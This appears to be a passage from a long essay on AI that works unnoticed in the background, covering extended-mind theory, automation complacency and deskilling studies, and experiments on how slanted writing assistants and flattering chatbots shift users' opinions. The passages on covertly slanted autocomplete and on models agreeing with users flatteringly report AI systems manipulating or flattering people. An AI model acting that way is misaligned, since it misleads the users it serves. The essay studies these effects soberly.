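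Wheeler's tentative solution is to make AI work like a road sign. A driver heading to Edinburgh Castle notices the sign, turns right and keeps driving, but she can question the sign if it contradicts what she knows about the city. He finds something similar in a device that researchers clipped to shopping trolleys. When a shopper scanned a product, lights showed how far the food had travelled and whether it was organic, and a face showed how her choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb them, though it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes the slowing down as a sign that they could assess the device critically. But they were checking other products rather than the device's accuracy, and an unhappy face could just as well have pushed them towards trusting it.

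A road sign informs a driver only as they pass it, but an agent may work for hours while its user is elsewhere. Its designer therefore has to decide when the agent should interrupt the user, which is the same problem calm technology faces. Proposals such as the Calm Agent framework also have to solve it.

### Whether the AI is part of the user's mind

The philosopher Andy Clark gives a reason to worry less about tools that vanish. In 1998 he and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts their thought experiment, in which two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, already had a belief about where the museum was, and that part of his belief was in the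 notebook. They defend this with a "parity principle", which *Situated Psychology* quotes: a process that people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head is part of thinking wherever it happens.

If a tool can be part of the mind, a user has less reason to insist on noticing it, just as people don't usually notice their own memory working. Wheeler quotes Clark's statement that ordinary memory "is not an object for us". Wheeler also quotes a 2018 paper by Carter and colleagues, who hold that people should normally use tools that extend the mind without consciously inspecting them each time.

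Wheeler sees the same premise as a reason to avoid extending minds with AI that people use without noticing. If a network used this way is part of someone's mind, then its classifications are among her own unconscious beliefs, and other people may judge her for acting on them.

Philosophers disagree about whether a tool must go unnoticed during use to count as part of the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes argue in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind* that it need not. If they are right, Otto's notebook can remain part of his mind even while he squints at a smudged address. A designer could then accept the theory of the extended mind and still build AI that people notice and question.

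For *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark built Digital Andy, which looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications and gives them to an OpenAI model with the user's question. They asked whether this AI system was itself extended in the way Otto is, which is a different question from whether an AI system extends its user. They concluded that the system wasn't extended, even though it depended on the stored passages for its answers about Clark's work. So even Clark, a leading defender of the extended mind, doesn't treat dependence on an outside resource as enough to make that resource part of a thinker.

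The comparison with memory fits a tool that stores facts much better than an agent that sends letters. Otto wrote the museum's address in his notebook himself, and the notebook doesn't change the address or act on it for him.

### Seeing through AI and seeing into it

Users may not have to choose between AI that stays out of the way and AI they can examine. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, distinguish seeing through a technology, when people stop noticing it as they use it, from seeing into it, when they can inspect it. They might inspect, for example, its algorithms and data, the energy and labour behind it, and the changes it causes in their own abilities. Seeing through a technology helps people act fluently, while seeing into it helps them reflect on how they use it and change that.

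Their main example is Google Maps. A driver needs directions she can follow without studying the app, and obtrusive alerts about every change of route could be dangerous. When she plans a journey at home, she may want to know why the app prefers one road and to change how it chooses. One app can support both uses at different times. Facebook's ranking of posts is their bad example, because people use it effortlessly but can see and change very little of how it works. Andrada and colleagues recommend that AI systems people use constantly combine some ease of use with some ability to see and change how they work, although they doubt that any system can offer a great deal of both at once.

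This is sensible advice for tools, but it depends on the driver having a quiet moment before she sets off. An agent that answers mail all day offers no such moment unless its designer creates one, and by the time the user reads a log in the evening, the replies have already gone out. The benefit also differs, because easy-to-follow directions help the driver to drive, while an unnoticed mail agent frees its user for other work without making her any better at dealing with her mail.

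### Spellcheck, a route planner and an agent that answers mail

The comparison with the cane assumes that the user does the task, notices what matters, makes the decisions and finds out when something goes wrong. These assumptions hold to different degrees for three kinds of software.

| | Spellcheck | Route planner | Agent that answers mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the task | The writer | The driver | The agent |
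| What the user still sees | The word and its sentence | The road ahead, but not the roads she didn't take | Nothing, unless she opens the messages |
| Who makes the choice | The writer, word by word | The software picks the route and the driver can refuse it | The agent, within its permissions |
| How she learns of a mistake | By rereading the page | Immediately if a road is closed, perhaps never if the route is slow | From a recipient who complains |

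Spellcheck is the closest to the cane, as long as it only underlines words. If it replaces them automatically, it may change a client's name to a common noun, and the writer may send the letter without noticing because no underline warned her.

Whether a route planner extends the driver's abilities or acts for her depends largely on how well she knows the city. Someone who has lived there for twenty years can see when the app is sending her over the wrong bridge. A visitor can't tell, so for him the app has taken over the hardest part of finding the way. He still steers and sees the red lights, so he keeps more control than the user of a mail agent.

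The comparison mostly fails for the mail agent. Even if it sends nothing without approval, it has already chosen which messages to answer and what to propose. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) call work with generative AI "midtended" when it falls between what a person intends and directs from within and what an extended process produces. A draft that the user half rewrites fits that description well. A reply that goes out unread fits it less well, because she intended little more than to have her mail answered.

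### Staff whom nobody watches

Defenders of background agents can reasonably reply that people have always let others perceive and decide for them without watching. A company director doesn't read every letter her secretary sends. Weiser conceded that many people want a butler and not just a better life, and that an agent may be the better model for filtering information and controlling who can reach the user, which is much of what a mail agent does. So an agent can be worth having even if it doesn't extend its user the way a cane does, but the user needs the kind of reasons to trust it that people have for trusting staff.

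Some of those reasons require attention, as Weiser noticed when he wrote about the effort of building and maintaining a team. The director can ignore the letters now because she read them for the first few months, corrected some and learned which questions the secretary would bring to her. The arrangement still takes a little of her attention, for example when they discuss a difficult client. A user could learn to rely on an agent the same way, by reading every draft at first and then only some.

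Other reasons have little to do with the director. The secretary came with references and would lose her job for forging a letter. She can tell that a request is odd without being given a rule about it. Clients who know her would ring if a letter didn't sound right, and an auditor may look at the books once a year.

An agent can have equivalents for some of this. Its maker can test it, limit its permissions and have it keep records, and the user can insist on approving anything that costs money. But it has no job to lose, so any penalty must fall on the company that makes it or the person who uses it. As with scribes, an update can also make what the user learned from months of reading drafts less useful. And a model that works for millions of people can make the same mistake in many inboxes at once, whereas a secretary's bad judgement affects one office, so somebody other than the user may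 have to watch for such mistakes.

Delegating to people has never been perfectly safe either. Heer and Khooshabeh cite the sociologist Susan Leigh Star on "hidden" work, such as the influence of secretaries on how scientists publish, and the presidents in Weiser's example don't control their bureaucracies. Employers accept some loss of control because they can usually find out what happened, overrule decisions and take the work back. People who let an agent handle their mail need to be able to do the same, and they can take the work back only if they still know how to do it.

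## What happens to checking and skill when a system works unnoticed

A user whose mail agent has answered her clients well for a year has little reason to keep reading its replies. But reading them also gave her practice in judging what clients want. When the agent eventually misreads a complaint as praise, she is less likely to notice than when she first installed it, and less able to correct the mistake.

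The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (Meng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) summarises her point, people have to step in when automation fails, but the automation has left them fewer chances to practise the judgement they need.

Later researchers separated several parts of the problem. Automation complacency is the decline in people's monitoring of an automated system that usually works. A complacent user who checks could still catch a mistake, but she may miss it if she has also lost the skill to recognize it. Even a skilled user may struggle to take back manual control, because people who only watch a system are less aware of the situation. Endsley and Kiris called this the "out-of-the-loop" problem in 1995. For example, the owner of the mail agent may write a good letter that contradicts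 what the agent promised the client last week.

Research on complacency has mostly dealt with people who supervise automated systems, such as pilots who are paid to watch the autopilot. People who buy an AI agent to handle their email want to avoid watching it themselves, so they have even less reason than pilots to monitor the agent.

### Fewer errors, but nobody checking

A simple formula shows how less checking can cancel out better software:

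uncaught errors = 1,000 actions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies to a user's clients and makes a mistake in 5% of them. The user reads every reply and catches 80% of the mistakes, so 10 of the 50 get through. The agent's maker then cuts the error rate to 1%, and the user stops reading the replies. In the next 1,000, the agent makes only 10 mistakes, but all of them get through, so clients receive as many bad replies as before even though the agent makes one-fifth as many mistakes.

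She may still be better off, because she no longer reads 1,000 replies. Her decision to stop is also understandable. She used to catch one mistake for every 25 replies she read, but at the new error rate she would have to read 125 to catch one. If each reply takes half a minute, that is about an hour per mistake, which is far too long to spend catching a misspelled name but worth spending to avoid losing a contract.

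Her position is worse if the error rate can change. If an update raises it back to 5%, a user who still catches 80% of mistakes lets 10 through, while one who has stopped checking lets 50 through and may not learn about the change until clients complain.

Some evidence suggests that people look less carefully when AI is looking too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when AI was searching the same images. It also cites a study of mammograms in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. These early experiments measured what doctors did with AI present or expected, so they couldn't show what happens after years of use.

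### Eight years of diabetes technology

Meng and colleagues interviewed 37 people with diabetes in 2017 and again in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, long enough to see their habits change. The participants were between 39 and 70 years old, about half lived in rural areas, and their education ranged from semi-literate to doctoral. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, the researchers asked participants about a recent occasion when they had used the technology and about what they did when no alert came.

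Over those years the technology took over more of the work. In 2017 most participants pricked a finger and read a single number. Many then switched to a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body that sends readings to a phone. From about 2019, apps increasingly interpreted the readings and warned users when their glucose was too high or too low, and later apps were meant to predict these highs and lows. By 2025 six participants had automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm uses the sensor's readings to adjust the dose from an insulin pump.

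Most participants began by trying to understand their data, a stage Meng and colleagues call "exploration and sensemaking". One ate similar meals on two days to see whether the readings changed in the same way. Another went back to the finger-prick test whenever the sensor's number didn't match how they felt.

In the next stage, "collaboration and delegation", participants stopped asking why their glucose had risen and followed the app's instructions. They mostly described this as a relief. Some still did part of the work, such as photographing their meals for the app or discussing shared readings with a doctor.

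The last stage is cognitive disengagement, in which people keep using a system after they have largely stopped interpreting or questioning its output. One woman said in 2025 that she no longer opened the app unless it sounded an alarm. A company that measures wearing time or responses to alerts would see her as a loyal and active user.

Of the 29 participants who completed all five interviews, 19 moved through all three stages. Seven showed only the first two, and three were never much engaged. Four of the seven had got their sensors only in 2024 or 2025, so they may not have had time to disengage. Excluding those four, 19 of the 22 people who began by interpreting their own data had largely stopped doing so.

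Trust was only part of the reason. Several participants were tired of constantly changing readings, and one said that looking at them didn't help because it was impossible to know how to judge them. Meng and colleagues argue that the devices replaced the work of understanding data with responding to prompts. Responding to prompts is easier but never ends, and people don't learn much from it.

The researchers also interviewed five doctors, five designers and five vendors of diabetes technology. One doctor cared more about whether a patient was in danger than about why. A designer wanted to turn complex information into simple signals, and a vendor wanted users to do as little as possible. These aims are sensible, but nobody was responsible for making sure patients could still read their own data.

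One patient assumed her glucose was normal if the device didn't remind her to do anything, but silence could also mean that she hadn't heard the alarm. The researchers discovered that she had severe hearing loss and that the device's volume was at its minimum, so she had missed many alerts. Years earlier, her sister, who could see the readings remotely, had phoned about a drop the patient hadn't noticed. Meng and colleagues treat the muted alarms as a low-stakes case and report no injury from them.

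Another patient received an insulin overdose when an automated delivery system malfunctioned. The patient now checks the readings whenever they feel unwell, even though a doctor said the fault probably wouldn't happen again. So people can go back to checking, although in this case it took a life-threatening failure. Two highly educated participants had kept questioning their devices without any such accident.

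Meng and colleagues relied on interviews, so they know what patients said about their habits but not how well those patients could still read a glucose curve. The sample was small and came from one region. No comparison group kept the technology of 2017, so the researchers can't separate the effects of long use from those of more capable devices or of patients getting older and busier over eight years. They recommend, but have not tested, designs that keep users able to question the readings.

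Disengagement may also have been a reasonable response to devices that worked. Meng and colleagues cite research in which automated insulin delivery improved patients' health and reduced their mental burden. They make a good case from their own study that many people interpret their data less as devices take over, but the study doesn't show how often this harms anyone, or whether people lose the ability to interpret the data or merely stop using it.

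### Colonoscopists with and without AI

Hospitals can measure a loss of skill more directly, because they already count some of the results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

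In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average.

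After AI was introduced, the doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Their rate with AI was 25.3%, which was higher than without it in the same months but no higher than before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had already grown used to it and did worse without it.

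The centres also became busier, though, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The two centres with the best initial results also declined most, which could be partly chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

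*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling. But a newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

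| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Less experienced Norwegian doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors' detection rate no longer differed significantly from their starting rate once they stopped using it. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

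The studies' results may differ because the researchers tested the doctors at different stages. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after doctors give up AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to help, which would be closer to complacency.

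The Norwegian trial can't rule out a small lasting loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase. They had also all had many months of ordinary practice, and any improvement from it could hide some damage from AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. A lasting loss as large as the fall in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma dropped by 31%, therefore looks unlikely. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from AI. Perhaps they gave it little attention and so had little reason to start relying on it.

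A temporary effect would still matter for background AI, because when a system breaks down, its users don't get a few months to readjust before working without it. They are in the same position as the Polish doctors, who had AI one day and not the next.

### Learning to program with AI

The colonoscopists had learned their skill before AI arrived, but people who start out with AI have to learn while it is available to do the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how this affects learning in 52 software developers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Shen did the research through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

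All the developers knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all 26 of them finished both programs, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

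The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more. Debugging is also one of the skills a person needs to check code written by AI.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four developers who had it write everything finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and averaged only 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They finished in about 22 minutes and averaged 65%, roughly the same as the people without AI. Two developers who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%.

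These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so the more curious ones may have learned more whatever method they used. The quiz came right after the task, so it measured what people learned in about half an hour with one library, which may not predict what they would know after a year in a job. Still, because access to AI was randomly assigned, it probably caused the overall gap.

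Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents and software that autocompletes code, because users don't have to write questions. Some of the developers reread the instructions and rewrote their questions several times, which probably helped them understand the task. An agent in the background would spare them that effort. The experiment didn't test this prediction, but *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers indirect support. Its participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

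Keeping people away from AI can also be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

An employer may not notice any of this, because companies mostly see finished work, which doesn't show whether the person who produced it understands it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 competitive programmers and points out that two people can produce the same work with AI although only one has used it to learn. Yao's results are consistent with the idea that supervised, AI-free contests admit the people who learned and exclude those who let AI practise for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that learning is also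 hard to measure across whole economies, because controlled experiments can measure it only on a small scale, and records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

### Skills worth losing

Losing a skill can be worthwhile. One patient in the diabetes study used to calculate everything before each meal, and now only roughly confirms what the automated system proposes. Few people would want to go back to doing the arithmetic. The UK's Science Media Centre collected expert comments on the Polish colonoscopy study, and one expert said of the loss of skill, "who cares if more cancer is identified".

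That reply depends on whether doctors find more with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital could accept somewhat worse unaided detection for a gain that large, provided the AI was almost always available. In the four Polish centres, however, detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI was introduced, so no gain offset the loss.

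Losing a skill is also safe only if people don't need it to notice that the system has failed. The diabetes patient can forget how to calculate a dose as long as they can still recognise low blood sugar, know that the pump may be wrong, and get help quickly. The patient with the muted alarms depended on the device both to measure her glucose and to alert her to problems, so the reply doesn't hold for her. In programming, Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact command syntax will matter less as AI improves. But their AI group fell furthest behind in debugging, which people need to check the AI's work.

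The time people have to respond matters too. Someone who has forgotten how to plan a route can stop the car and work it out. A patient whose pump has delivered too much insulin may have very little time to learn what to do, and a doctor can't relearn a skill during a colonoscopy.

What people would have done without the technology also matters. Three of the diabetes patients had never interpreted their readings much, which Meng and colleagues link to limited education and digital literacy. These patients probably lost little skill through automation, and they may have received better care than they could have managed alone. A trainee programmer is different because, without AI, she would have learned to debug.

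Relying on AI may be reasonable for one person but not for a whole profession. The expert who asked who cares also acknowledged the opposing argument that unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes widely, as a mail agent can in many inboxes. If one doctor becomes worse at finding growths without AI, a colleague may still notice that the system keeps missing a certain kind. If all doctors rely on it, they may all miss the same growths, and their detection rates won't show this because a hospital can count only the growths that somebody finds.

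## Influence that users do not notice

A user who has stopped checking her mail agent for mistakes is not checking it for bias either. Bias can be harder to spot, because every result may look fine on its own. A travel assistant might keep putting one airline at the top of the list even though all the flights are real and all the prices are correct.

Software can steer people without telling them anything false. It can fill in a default answer, put one option above the others, suggest the words they use, or make an offer when they are most likely to accept it.

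### Susser's argument about hidden influence

*Invisible Influence*, a 2019 conference paper by the philosopher Daniel Susser, argues that tools people have stopped noticing are well placed to manipulate them. Susser defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, which doesn't have to involve force or a lie.

Susser starts from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. People make most decisions quickly, so the way someone arranges their options, which Thaler and Sunstein call the "choice architecture", affects what they choose. In a cafeteria, for example, people are more likely to take the food at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. Websites and apps can do this because they hold data about each user's habits and weaknesses and can change what they show her on each visit.

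Susser then adds Heidegger's point that people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it. A user therefore stops noticing the software that tailors her choices, which makes its influence hard for her to see. He thinks this harms her in two ways. She acts for reasons she doesn't understand and so can't endorse, and she probably ends up worse off, since people usually look after their own interests when they decide for themselves.

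One of his examples is Garmin Connect, an app for fitness trackers. When it detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline and a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another is Uber, which used to show drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra fare in each area. In 2015 it removed the fares but kept the colours, so drivers who had learned to head for the red areas could no longer tell what they would earn there.

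These examples support Susser's definition better than his claim about unnoticed tools. Uber's drivers had every reason to study the map, and the Garmin user was looking at the list. She didn't know that one of the tips was an advertisement, and she could have missed this however closely she watched the app. Paying no attention to a tool makes manipulation easier mainly because users who never think about it are less likely to wonder whose interests it serves.

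### Influence that people would accept

Much unnoticed influence is harmless, and people choose some of it. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. Someone who sets her phone to dim at eleven may go to bed earlier without thinking about the setting. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues that AI could save consumers money and protect their health by helping them choose when they lack information or neglect their future selves. He also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit those weaknesses.

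Susser thinks it is plainly wrong to use hidden influence against people's interests, but in a footnote he leaves open whether it is also wrong to use it for their own good.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the user would object if she found out. She is unlikely to object to the dimming phone, since she set it up herself, but she might well object to the sleep programme. This test works less well when people say they dislike an influence in general but accept it in practice, as many did in one of the experiments on AI writing assistants.

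### Writing assistants with a slant

Predictive text can change what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when the suggested words leaned positive and more negative reviews when the words leaned negative. The next question was whether suggestions could also change what people think.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad.

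People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Researchers usually consider shifts of this size small.

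The participants who wrote fastest leaned furthest towards the assistant's side, perhaps because they were paid and accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But those who spent four to six minutes on the post also showed a clear effect, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed with it. These figures may understate how many noticed, because the question asked about both qualities at once and a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. None of the three groups received a warning, so the experiment couldn't show whether one would have helped.

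### Warnings about the slant

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and others later tested warnings in work published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing from GPT-3.5, a slightly newer model. The second group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of the words, but their opinions shifted too.

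Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and the list changed opinions less than the suggestions did. The arguments alone therefore don't seem to explain the whole shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it, but the experiments weren't designed to test these explanations.

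The second experiment was a better test of whether opinions changed, because the researchers had asked its 1,097 participants for their views weeks earlier. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote alone did not.

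The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, which people may find easier to ignore. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion to work.

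About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

Naaman points out that a small shift can matter when millions of people use the same model, and that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the outcome of an election. But answering a survey minutes after writing an essay is different from voting, and nobody knows yet whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. Both teams deliberately slanted their assistants. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. An ordinary assistant would rarely be so one-sided, but people use ordinary assistants for much longer than one essay.

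### Why writers feel in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how the influence works while people write. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking.

The suggestions appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, often while still deciding what to say. Judging a finished sentence takes less effort than composing one, so writers began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view. One said suggestions were "more like a default". Another had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A third read the first few suggestions carefully and then started accepting them without reading to the end, much as some of the diabetes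 patients stopped looking at their readings.

Writers felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any sentence. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered, and those ideas affected even the text they wrote themselves. In 1,291 recorded writing sessions, people were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, and this wasn't only because they had accepted its text. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he knows the idea was his.

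### A slant that nobody intended

Ordinary writing assistants can have a slant too. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or text, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

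About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. When AI had helped, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed better educated and richer. All three models had broadly the same effects.

Most writers said they did not want AI to make them sound more extreme. So in a second study, with 669 new writers, the researchers showed some of them a notice that AI tends to do this. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

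Asking whether the user would object no longer gives a clear answer here, because writers objected to the exaggeration in general and then approved paragraphs that contained it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that writers probably aren't just unaware that AI can distort their views, and some may accept a little exaggeration in return for clearer prose. But a writer who knows that AI exaggerates can still fail to realise that it has exaggerated her views, because a general notice doesn't show her how readers will see her own paragraph.

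The slant also affects readers. In a further study, readers placed more trust in writers who had used AI, and the AI text was more persuasive when it distorted more. Developers may have little reason to fix this, because writers were less willing to accept the AI's paragraphs when the researchers steered it to distort less.

Nobody set out to influence the readers, so it would be odd to call any of this manipulation. Hidden influence can therefore do harm even without a manipulator.

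### When the AI is in plain view

The writers in these experiments knew that they were using AI. In the studies of slanted assistants, the AI's suggestions appeared where they were typing, and some writers found them hard to ignore. One trained writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed typed as fast as possible to keep the suggestions from appearing. Most writers still did not notice the slant or its effect on them.

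The suggestions seem to have worked partly by interrupting people while they were thinking, which calm technology should not do. A quieter assistant, such as a spellchecker that only underlines words, might influence its users less. None of these experiments compared a slanted AI that writers could see with the same AI working unseen, so they can't show that hiding AI makes its influence stronger.

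Other research shows that AI can influence people even when they know it is there. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an answer they knew came from an AI system. The system was biased, and when its answer differed from theirs, people changed their own about a third of the time.

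Knowing that a machine is flattering you doesn't protect you from the flattery, according to a 30-year-old paper by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The site also covers a 2026 study in *Science* which found that 11 AI models agreed with users nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models that gave them "objective" or "fair".

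So most of this evidence counts against biased or flattering AI in general, including a chatbot that has the user's full attention. It counts against background AI specifically only if people would resist the influence once they noticed the AI or learned what it was doing. The readers in Röttger and colleagues' study might have resisted if they had known that AI had shaped what they read, but the study had no group of readers who were told. Resistance is more likely with paid recommendations, because a user who knows that a seller paid for a recommendation has an obvious reason to doubt it.

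### Advertising inside assistants

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only users of the Free plan and Go, the cheaper paid plan, see them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that by September the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

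OpenAI says it labels the ads clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* explains that the system chooses ads based partly on the current conversation and what the user seems to want. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT. Someone who asks about meals while training for a marathon might see an ad for grocery delivery.

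This is similar to Garmin's timing, except that the ad is labeled. If the label is clear, the user knows the grocery company paid to appear, which leaves much less of the influence hidden. She may still not know why the ad appeared at that moment.

Regulators also care whether people can recognise an ad. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a 2015 US Federal Trade Commission policy that treats unidentifiable advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. The European Union's AI Act bans AI that causes significant harm through subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques. A1.ro's *ChatGPT introduce reclame pe platformă și în România* reports that researchers and consumer groups consider chatbots a hard case for this rule, because an ad in the same friendly tone as the rest of a conversation is difficult to recognise as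 persuasion.

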